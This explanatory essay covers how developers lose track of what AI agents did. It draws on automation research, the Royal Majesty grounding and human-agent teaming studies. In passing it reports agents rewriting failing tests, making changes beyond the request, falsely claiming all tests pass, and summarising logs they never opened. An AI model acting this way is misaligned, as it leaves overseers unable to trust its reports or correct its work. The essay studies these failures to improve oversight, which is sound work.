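# How people lose track of what an AI system has done in shared work

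## What people need to know about a machine's work, and where they learn it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs software on a developer's behalf. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge some customers twice for delivery, then goes to lunch. Forty minutes later, the agent reports, "Done, all tests pass." The developer cannot tell from this message alone what the agent did. The agent may have fixed the fault and run every test the shop has, or it may have run only the tests for the delivery page. It may have rewritten a failing test to make it pass, or fixed the fault but also changed the refund code, which nobody had asked for.

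Anyone who shares a task with a machine relies on some account of what the machine did. This difficulty is older than AI, and ship's officers, pilots and chemical plant staff faced it long before software developers did. In all these trades, the operator is the person responsible for supervising the machine's work.

In general, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, not only by writing text. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) say today's agents are new because they run on generative models that take instructions in ordinary language, and because they can use tools. A tool call is one action through software, such as reading a file or running a command. Repairing the delivery charge might take dozens of tool calls, and the developer sees little of that work. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public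 incidents with coding agents, points out that everything from interpreting the request to carrying out the chosen action happens out of view during one turn of a chat.

### Where the developer can look

The developer can learn what happened from the stated plan, the action log, the agent's self-report, the live display and the changed work itself.

An agent writes its plan before it starts work, often with corrections from the developer, but nothing forces it to follow the plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. They found that several treated the plan as an accurate representation of the work, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between."

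The software around the agent records its tool calls in an action log. Because the agent does not write the log, it is usually the best evidence of which actions took place. It is weaker evidence of what those actions accomplished. An entry can show that the agent ran the tests, but not whether any test covers double charging, and a single command can start a script that does many things the log does not list. Logs are also long and tedious to read.

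The self-report is the agent's own written statement of what it did, usually its final message. A language model generates this message the same way it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the log. Researchers have begun to measure how far the two differ. "All tests pass" is an outcome claim, meaning it states that a result was reached, while "I ran the tests" states only that an action was taken. The developer can quickly check the log to see whether the tests ran, but to check that they all passed, the developer also needs their output and some idea of what they cover.

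While the agent works, its interface shows a selection of the steps, explanations and screenshots that make up the trace. The product's designers choose what appears and how far to condense it, so the display can leave out an important step. It can also lag behind the agent's work, and it doesn't help someone who is away from the screen. It is unclear how many developers watch. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely did, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. The results may differ partly because the interviewees mostly delegated small jobs that finished quickly, and partly because people can "watch" a screen without taking in much. The most common reason for intervening, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% named changes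 beyond the request. The final message is a poor place to discover either problem, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will base its report on the same misunderstanding.

The remaining place to look is the changed work itself. A diff shows the lines added, removed or changed in a file. Software computes it by comparing two versions, so it does not depend on the agent's own account. But a diff covers only files, so it does not show an email sent or a customer record deleted along the way. Somebody also has to read it. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees called their understanding of agent-written code "very surface level", and others complained that they had to review everything again after every correction. Many therefore looked at the test results instead and took a pass as a guarantee.

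In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent whose code was either correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that still passed the checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

### Supervising work one no longer does

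In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation of why telling people to pay attention is not enough. Writing about process plants and flight decks, she observed that a designer who distrusts human operators automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rest. The rest includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

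Taking over requires skills, which fade without use, and a sense of what the process is currently doing, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that sense, but an operator called in by an alarm has not had that time. Monitoring is also difficult, and Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The usual remedy was to make operators keep a log, which fails because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

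Bainbridge's deeper objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and on more criteria than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable in general, and it is hard to see what that judgement would rest on where human judgement was too weak for the job in the first place. She called this "an impossible task". She added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects are a small modern example of such hidden faults.

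Some of this does not apply to software, because developers can take their time reading code, whereas a chemical process keeps changing while its operator thinks. But in both cases people lose knowledge when they don't do the work themselves, a parallel that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws explicitly. Developers notice this loss themselves. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on how much freedom to give coding agents, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about the erosion of their own understanding of the code. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 developers at work. They started from a standard account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which people plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. To fit coding agents, they had to add stages for waiting and review,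 among others. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while waiting.

### Situation awareness and common ground

Situation awareness is one of two concepts that describe what the developer lacks on returning to the desk. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as having three levels, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The developer would have to notice that the agent edited the shop's refund code, understand that refunds now omit the delivery charge, and foresee the complaints after the next release. A diff makes the edit easy to notice, but the other two levels depend on knowing the shop.

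Building on Bainbridge, Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that the more extensive and reliable automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. They also can't rely on their own sense of how aware they are. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which objective measures of people's awareness correlated very poorly with how aware they believed they were.

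Situation awareness belongs to one person, while common ground is shared by at least two. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions on which joint activity rests, which people have to keep updating. Each contribution to a conversation has two phases, in which one person presents something and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The evidence can be a nod, continued attention or a fitting next turn, since someone who answers a question sensibly has presumably understood it. Both people go on once they believe that the understanding is good enough for their current purpose, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

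With an agent, that last kind of evidence is weaker in both directions. "Done, all tests pass" is a fitting reply to the request, and from a colleague it would suggest that they had understood it. But an agent that had misread the request could write the same reply just as fluently. Endsley makes the related point that people find it harder to judge how far to trust an AI system when its language is more natural. In the other direction, the developer may answer "great, put it live". Between people that counts as accepting the report, though the developer may have read none of the work behind it. Clark and Brennan also hold that people minimise the total effort both sides spend on reaching understanding. A four-word report takes little effort to write or read, but it saves effort overall only if it is right.

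Researchers now apply the concept of common ground to work with AI, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a test for it. In this setting, common ground means practical alignment on the goal and the state of the work. It does not require an agent to understand anything as a person does. Bansal and colleagues use the concept in this sense.

### What an agent has to convey

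Bansal and colleagues use this idea to derive twelve challenges for communication between people and agents. Three concern what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, the user's preferences, and what to do differently next time. Four apply to all communication between the two. The remaining five are questions the user needs the agent to answer.

| The user's question | What can happen without an answer |
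|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | ChatGPT, asked to chart a public dataset about leaves, plotted simulated data, because its code tool could not reach the internet. |
| What is it about to do? | An agent that manages storage deletes old files, among them project documents the user had meant to review. |
| What is it doing now? | A shopping agent finds that the cheapest shop cannot ship until next month, and the user hears of it too late to step in. |
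| Were there side effects? | An agent booking a flight also signs the user up for a credit card, to get a better deal. |
| Was the goal achieved? | An agent delivers a 100-page literature survey that may contain invented references, and checking it takes considerable effort. |

Only the leaf chart is a real case. The list draws on agent builders' experience and earlier research rather than an experiment, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

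Verification is one of two general challenges that bear directly on the developer's problem. Users need a practical way to check what they are told. An agent repairing a bug can fail in many ways that a brief report would not show, such as neglecting to update the tests or removing an unrelated function. Bansal and colleagues suggest an overview of the agent's activity that users can expand for detail, and links from its output to primary sources.

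The other is the level of detail, which conflicts with verification. They imagine an agent that runs someone's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. The agent moves a post to a time that coincides with a sensitive event in the industry, and reports the move in one of dozens of notices. The user misses the notice, and the post causes a backlash. Developers seem to want something in between. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected occurred. Bansal and colleagues likewise propose that an agent should bring up the steps likely to surprise the user. That is sensible, but the agent already needs some of the common ground that these reports are meant to create. If it took the refund code to be part of the job, it has no reason to flag the change.

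### Four ways an account can fail

An account of a machine's work can let its reader down in four distinct ways, which call for different remedies.

- There is no account. The agent changed the refund code, and neither a log nor a message records it.
- The account is incomplete. The message mentions the delivery fix and leaves out the refund code. "All tests pass" can fail in this way too, when it is true but no test covers the fault.
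- The account is false. The agent writes that all tests pass when two failed, or when it never ran them. The statement is false whether or not anything like an intention to deceive lies behind it.
- The account is correct and nobody reads it. The log shows the edit to the refund code at line 212, and the developer has already put the new version live.

Better logs help with the first two problems and let a reader expose the third. They don't help with the fourth, and may make it worse by giving people more to skip. Several of these problems can also occur in the same job. For example, a false message does the most harm when nobody reads the accurate log beside it.

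All four concern what the machine did, which the National Academies committee distinguishes from why it did it. The committee uses "display transparency" for a real-time understanding of a system's actions and "explainability" for backward-looking information about the reasoning that led to them. When time is short, the committee expects people to decide mainly from the display and to use explanations to understand the system better for the next occasion.

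The two also differ in how easily people can check them. If the agent writes that it changed the refund code because refunds and delivery charges share a function, the developer can confirm the change in the diff and the shared function in the code. It is much harder to establish whether that was the agent's reason, since the log of tool calls doesn't record reasons. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that about one in ten explanations were wrong, all delivered with confidence. Yet explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system even when the explanations add no meaningful information, according to research the National Academies committee reviewed. Another developer in the interviews checked an agent's work by skimming its stated reasons and closing summary, and was satisfied that "it did the right thing based on what it said".

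## The grounding of the Royal Majesty and the study of automation surprises

A correct account can be in front of an operator for more than a day without anyone taking it in, as happened on the Royal Majesty. The cruise ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage from the officers' testimony, the ship's logs and tests of the equipment.

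### How the ship drifted 17 miles

An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. The ship left the pier just after noon on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the receiver's antenna cable came loose from its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice, but investigators could not determine what broke the connection. The satellite signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good shortly after 13:11.

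Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point and the ship's speed and heading. The estimate did not correct for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship sideways by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour, while the estimated position stayed on the planned line. When the ship hit Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25 the next evening, it was about 17 nautical miles west of that line. The NTSB says the crew missed the error for "more than 34 hours", which fits the time since departure, but the first logged loss of signal was about 33 and a half hours before the grounding.

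A mode is a state that changes how a machine responds to the same input. The receiver had changed mode, but the autopilot did not react. Each message from the receiver carried a label for the type of device and a flag for whether the data were valid. Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept the GPS label in both modes and used the flag to mark dead reckoning as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had programmed it to use the label and ignore the flag. Its designers assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank positions, unchanging positions or nothing at all. The NTSB thought STN Atlas should have used the flag, but it also faulted the industry's data standard, which had no agreed way to mark a position as dead reckoning.

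The autopilot did have a loud alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. While the receiver used satellites, its position stayed close to the ship's true position, so a large gap between the two estimates was a useful warning. Once the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, and they agreed almost perfectly however far off course the ship was. The alarm never sounded, even though the ship ended up more than 150 times the alarm's limit from its displayed position.

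### Why nobody noticed the warning

The receiver signalled its change of mode in four ways. It gave a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm. It displayed SOL, meaning it had no valid satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning, and kept both on its screen. It set the flag that the autopilot ignored. It also closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

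The officer on watch could spend most of a four-hour shift at a central console. The receiver was in the chart room behind it, so its chirps were probably out of earshot. A detailed map at the console kept showing the ship on course, and nothing on the map changed when the source of the positions changed.

Distance is only part of the explanation. The officers plotted the receiver's coordinates on a chart every hour. If they kept to that schedule, they read a screen showing SOL and DR more than thirty times. They all knew what the letters meant, but all the watch officers testified that they had not seen them. The letters were much smaller than the ordinary status information, and the coordinates looked the same in either mode.

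When the GPS had been unreliable on earlier trips, the map had jumped about and the autopilot's loud alarm had usually gone off, so the crew had come to expect those warnings. The officers relied on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and stopped checking the letters. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", a term from the aviation researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. It adds that the letters had appeared so often during brief interruptions that the officers may have learned to ignore them.

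An automatic logger on the bridge also showed signs of the fault. It took its course data from the GPS receiver, and for the rest of the voyage it recorded headings that alternated between 197° and 0° while the ship was steering about 336°. Investigators later used these entries to work out when the signal was lost, but anyone who had read them at sea could have seen that something was wrong.

### The checks the crew could have made

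Plotting positions by hand did not check the automation, because the officers were plotting the GPS receiver's own figures, so the chart and the map were bound to agree. The ship also carried an independent source, a Loran-C receiver, which calculates positions from radio stations on land. It gave the correct position at the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because by 19:20 the ship was some 15 miles from where it was supposed to be. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The second officer, who had the last watch, said he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but unless he compared the two, he had little chance of discovering that the GPS had failed.

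The depth alarm could have helped too. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at 0, the setting for harbour. At the usual setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The captain asked the officers whether they had passed the buoys that marked the shipping lane. The chief officer had seen a radar target at about the expected time and place, but could not identify it by eye in the glare of the setting sun. He reported that the ship had passed the first buoy and did not mention the glare. The target was probably a buoy marking a wreck outside the lane. When the captain later asked about the next buoy, the second officer said he had seen it, although he had not. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain therefore took his report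 as independent confirmation of the ship's position, when it was based on the same wrong position as the map.

Lookouts also reported a yellow light, several high red lights and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lane. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. When the ship veered at 22:20, the captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

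The NTSB found that the probable cause of the grounding was the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them properly, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act.

### Surprises in the cockpit

An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect. A frequent cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. Some coding tools have made mode confusion more likely by hiding their modes. The officers of the Royal Majesty were surprised only minutes before the grounding, because everything they were watching had looked normal. Airline pilots often notice sooner that something is odd, so researchers can ask them about it.

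Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of the flight management system, a set of cockpit computers that can fly a programmed route in many modes. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of Boeing 737-300s at one airline and received 135 replies. The pilots reported being surprised by how the system calculated climbs and descents (38 reports) and by mode changes that nobody had commanded (28 reports). In one case, a crew waited for a descent that never began, because they had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. Their speed fell from 280 to 190 knots, and when they started the descent themselves, the plane lost 6,000 feet a minute. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how common they are.

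The second study followed ten crews through 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered routine operations, but even late in training they had trouble applying what they knew to unusual situations. A pilot who could explain what the automatic throttles did during a normal take-off might be unable to work out what they would do if the crew aborted the take-off.

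For the third study, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had used the system for an average of about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training. The researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles return to take-off power after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect them. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. In another test, the researchers cut off the signal that guides a plane down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the guidance had disappeared.

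Few of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks, and some of their mistakes were in describing what they would do rather than in doing it. Still, the results show that people can operate a system well for years without being able to predict its behaviour in less familiar conditions. Sarter and Woods quote Wiener on the three questions pilots most often ask in automated cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. On the Royal Majesty, the crew seemed to have the answers to all three questions on the map.

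### Is the problem automation or poor feedback?

Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the fault in such cases lies in poor feedback rather than in automation itself, which offers an alternative to giving more of the work back to people. One of Norman's examples is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

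Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. As the plane became harder to keep straight, the first officer would probably have mentioned needing to correct it more and more, and the crew would have looked for the cause. To show that people can fail in the same way without automation, Norman describes a commuter plane that crashed in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated. The captain rarely answered the first officer's callouts, so the silence did not alarm the first officer.

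According to Norman, designers neglect feedback because the automation works without it. People need feedback for when the automation fails, and it should be continual and informative without nagging. Norman admits that nobody yet knew how to build this. More alarms would not help, since crews already had too many. Making the information available was not enough either. Autopilots move the pilots' control wheel, so the 747's crew could in theory have seen the autopilot compensating. Norman took part in an informal simulator session that recreated another incident, a fuel leak in which the wheel had slowly turned. The second officer in the simulator missed the turned wheel despite having read the accident report.

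Much of the Royal Majesty accident supports Norman's argument. The receiver was sending a flag marking its positions as invalid, and a clear message on the console could have alerted the officer. But the accident also shows that feedback about the automation's own effort, such as the first officer's remark, is not always enough. The autopilot had no growing correction to report, because according to its data the ship was on course. It needed an independent position to detect the drift. The Loran-C receiver was sending one, but the autopilot used only one source at a time and could not compare the two.

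The lookouts are a harder problem for Norman's argument, because they gave the second officer the kind of ordinary spoken feedback that Norman wanted from machines, and the officer ignored it. Norman could plausibly reply that a few words from a lookout were unlikely to outweigh a convincing map from a system that had been reliable for years. But then good feedback also depends on an operator who is trained and willing to doubt the display. Norman gives this more weight in a later essay that discusses self-driving cars, where he warns that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent.

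### Searching for surprises in advance

Designers can look for some of these mismatches before a ship sails. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the automation as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A second state machine describes what the operator believes. A program called a model checker then runs both through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree.

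Rushby's example comes from a simulator study of the MD-88 airliner. A pilot can set a target altitude and arm a "capture", which makes the plane level off there. Near that altitude, the plane automatically enters a levelling-off mode and disarms the capture. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the plane leaves that mode, and nothing is left to stop the climb. One captain made that adjustment a tenth of a second after the automatic change, and the plane climbed through its assigned 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500. The captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the captain had armed the capture, and the automatic change had disarmed it.

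In Rushby's model, the plane has four climb modes and a capture that is either armed or not. The pilot either believes the plane will stop at the target altitude or doesn't. The answer should be "yes" exactly when the capture is armed or the plane is in its levelling-off mode. The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks this rule: the pilot arms the capture, the plane approaches the target, and the pilot changes the rate of climb. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had proposed. It removed this surprise but introduced another, because choosing to hold the current altitude now disarmed the capture. Correcting that exposed a third problem. After one more change, the program searched all seven possible states and found no disagreement between the pilot's belief and the plane's state.

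In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied the technique to systems with a human driver. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's state.

The method can be applied to the Royal Majesty with a very small model. The ship's positions come either from satellites or from dead reckoning, and the officer believes one or the other, which gives four combinations. At the start, the positions come from satellites and the officer believes they do. The signal can then fail, the watch can change, and the officer can plot a position, in any order. The rule is that the officer's belief must be correct whenever the officer plots a position. In the model, officers assume the positions come from satellites until something alerts them, and a relieving officer also starts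 out assuming this.

| Version of the bridge | Shortest sequence that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| As it sailed, with officers relying on the autopilot's alarm | The signal fails; the officer plots a position. |
| With a loud external alarm that the officer can silence | The signal fails and the officer silences the alarm; the watch changes; the new officer plots a position. |
| With a label showing the source, which officers read before every plot | None. |

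The alarm would have been a great improvement, since the first officer to hear it could have looked for the loose cable. The second sequence happens only if that officer neither fixes the problem nor tells the next officer about it. This is plausible, because the chief officer did not tell his relief how he had identified the buoy.

The Royal Majesty already had the kind of label that makes the last version look safe. The letters DR were on the screen from which the officers copied their positions. If the model assumes that the officers read those letters, the program will find nothing wrong with the ship, even though it ran aground. Rushby makes the same kind of assumption when he tests a forgetful pilot who avoids surprises by checking an indicator light before every action. He acknowledges that the method does not cover problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention. It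 can establish that a display contains enough information to keep the operator's beliefs correct, but researchers need experiments with people to find out whether they will read it.

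## Experiments in which people and software share one task

When software does one of the jobs in a crew, the people need it to give them information in time, often before they know to ask for it. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, tested this by replacing one of the three members of a simulated drone crew with a program.

### A software pilot

The crew's job was to photograph targets. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about the next target and any limits on speed or altitude. The pilot flew the drone and agreed a speed and altitude with the photographer, who then told the others whether the picture was good. They communicated only by text chat. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets in each.

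Ten crews had the software pilot and ten had an inexperienced human pilot. In the remaining ten, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script of questions and updates that got information to the others on time. According to the project's final report, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software from about 2,400 if-then rules on top of ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The software had trouble with free-form English, so the researchers gave its human partners template sentences and warned them against abbreviations such as "A=50-200", where A could mean airspeed or altitude.

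The researchers call it "pushing" when a crew member passes on information unasked, and "pulling" when someone has to request it. To measure both, two experimenters tagged the crews' messages by type. Status updates were the main sign of pushing, and inquiries and repeated requests were signs of pulling.

| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
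| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Inquiries, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |

The gap in mission score between the software and novice crews could easily be due to chance, but the software crews were reliably less efficient at getting each photograph. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews asked for information more than they volunteered it. The data only partly support this, because repeated requests were rare in all crews and the software crews asked the fewest questions. It is clearer that the software crews volunteered less and did not change with practice. The novice crews' questions fell by almost half over the five missions, plausibly because people learned what their partners needed and sent it earlier. The templates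 may also explain some of the difference, since people who have to write in set sentences probably volunteer less.

In 120 test runs with simple programs as its partners, the software pilot averaged 889 points on the pilot's individual score, compared with about 765 for the novice pilots in the experiment. With human partners, it averaged 608. In four missions it stopped interacting with its crew, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers attributed this to technical difficulties and replaced the missing mission scores with statistical estimates. The finding that crews with the software pilot did as well as novice crews therefore leaves out the pilot's worst failures.

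### What partners owe each other

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, had already described what such a pilot lacks. (David Woods also worked on the cockpit studies with Sarter.) They list four requirements for joint activity:

- The participants agree, often tacitly, to work together, which includes repairing misunderstandings and giving notice before dropping out. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact.
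- They are mutually predictable, because people can plan their own actions only if they can foresee what the others will do.
- They are mutually directable, so that each can change what the others do when conditions or priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, and watch for signs that it is wearing away.

The last requirement takes continual work. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The display did not show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander phoned to make sure that one staff member had.

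The silent pilot broke the Basic Compact and harmed the crew by being unpredictable. A photographer needs to know what speed and altitude to expect. When the pilot doesn't answer, the photographer can't tell whether it is busy, has failed to understand the message or has stopped working, and so can't decide whether to wait, rephrase the message or call for help. Even an automatic notice that the pilot had stopped responding would have given the photographer enough information to decide.

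Klein and colleagues thought that no automation foreseeable at the time could enter fully into the kind of compact people make with each other. Fifteen years later, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) gave a reason in a US Army report, *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*. Teammates must know when to offer information and when to ask for it, and software that cannot model what its partners are thinking struggles to anticipate what they will need. Language models have since made the template sentences unnecessary, but anticipating what partners need has been harder to solve. Several later studies record the problem, including *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), which lists ignoring a partner's request for information among the errors language-model agents make.

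### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question in office work. Each agent shared a workspace with a user, and together they did one of three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, or analysing tables of data. Either partner could edit the work or send a message without waiting for a turn.

In the real condition, 99 people completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent running on GPT-4o. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o played the user and had preferences or background knowledge that the agent could learn only by communicating. The agents in that condition ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B. These models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

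To classify the failures, the researchers read all the real sessions and drew up a list of 26 error types in five groups. Three of the researchers then labelled 150 sessions from each condition by hand. One session could contain several errors.

| Error by the agent | Real sessions | Simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Any communication error** | **65%** | **80%** |
| Gave no progress updates or no notice of completion | 33% | 27% |
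| Did not confirm or announce actions beforehand | 29% | 46% |
| Worked on tasks without informing the user | 23% | 24% |
| Gave no estimate of when it would finish | 15% | 13% |
| Summarised its actions inadequately | 14% | 14% |
| **Any situational awareness error** | **40%** | **47%** |
| Took a critical action without getting confirmation | 18% | 8% |
| Repeated questions, neglecting earlier exchanges | 13% | 26% |

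"Situational awareness" here means the agent's grasp of the task and the conversation, not the user's. The 65% figure is broad because a missing time estimate is enough to count. Inadequate summaries, the error closest to a bad self-report, appeared in 14% of real sessions. The study had no pairs of human colleagues for comparison, and people often forget to send progress updates too. Shao and colleagues note that an interface that shows the agent's actions as they happen could prevent some of these errors.

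One session shows how a user and an agent can lose common ground even when neither writes anything false. The user wanted to know how COVID-19 had affected birth rates. The agent found words in a column that should have held only numbers and asked what to do. The user told it to remove those rows. The agent agreed and promised to report on its progress, then ran ten blocks of code before sending another message. In that message, it asked which birth outcomes to focus on and mentioned in passing that it had been "working on cleaning the datasets". The user answered, the agent ran four more blocks and edited the shared document, and the user ended the session.

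The agent sent the user no message saying how many rows it had removed. If the only problem was a stray column heading, the loss was trivial, but if half the column contained text, the analysis used only half the data. The user could have checked the shared notebook, as the staff member in the army exercise could have checked the display. Shao and colleagues present the session as an example of an agent taking nearly all the initiative, and don't call it a failure. It is a failure by Klein and colleagues' standard, because the agent and the user stopped checking that they understood the data the same way.

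### What newer models pass on

The best models of 2026 are much better at this, although most of the evidence comes from agents working with software. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models in small teams. One teammate followed a script that created a problem, and the others were language models. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when it had all the facts, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

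In some tasks, a teammate held the deciding fact without realising it mattered, and the model had to draw it out. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while seven models with publicly available weights passed 30%. The tests of initiative are more like situations where a model must pass on information unasked, because the team needed something that was nobody's job. The leading models passed 73% of these tests and the open-weight models passed 16%.

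In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of its 91 failures to take the initiative. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise by 9% on Monday, the day a colleague on leave was due to place an £18,640 order. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones. An agent with many jobs may therefore be least likely to mention a problem when its supervisor is also too busy to look.

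Agents also fail to check whether their partner can use the information they send. In *CollabSim* (2026), an agent running on Llama 4 had to guide a partner across a map. It told the partner to continue south to a stone wall without asking whether the wall was on the partner's map, and did not correct the instruction when the maps turned out to differ.

An agent that reports on the work of many others can also describe work it has not checked. Wu and colleagues had models review teammates' test logs. One log was missing entries that would have revealed a forbidden edit. With sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion, and still made a claim about all of them in 74% of runs. They never did this with one or four teammates. In one of the sixteen-teammate runs, Opus opened four logs and described what was in all sixteen. The task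 was manageable, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log in every run. A developer relying on Opus's summary could not tell from its wording that twelve logs had gone unread.

### The cost of keeping each other informed

Klein and colleagues warn against simply having agents send more messages. Two of their ten challenges are that partners must help manage each other's attention and keep the effort of coordination down. A fixed rule for when to speak up usually prompts a message too early or too late, because it doesn't account for what the other person is doing.

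Messages between coding agents can take more effort than they are worth. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add two features to the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. They sent repetitive status updates, left direct questions unanswered and wrote too late to affect each other's decisions. Their messages reduced the number of clashing edits but did not raise their overall success rate. *AgentWorld* (2026), which put teams of agents in an online role-playing game, likewise found that the model that sent the most messages came only third. Stale or redundant messages made up 37.7% of the communication errors by Gemini 3 Flash.

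*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) helps explain why sending more information is a poor remedy. It distinguishes three faults: the format of a message can lose essential information, the sender can leave out relevant evidence, or the recipient can fail to use it. Sending more information helps mainly with the second fault and can make the third worse.

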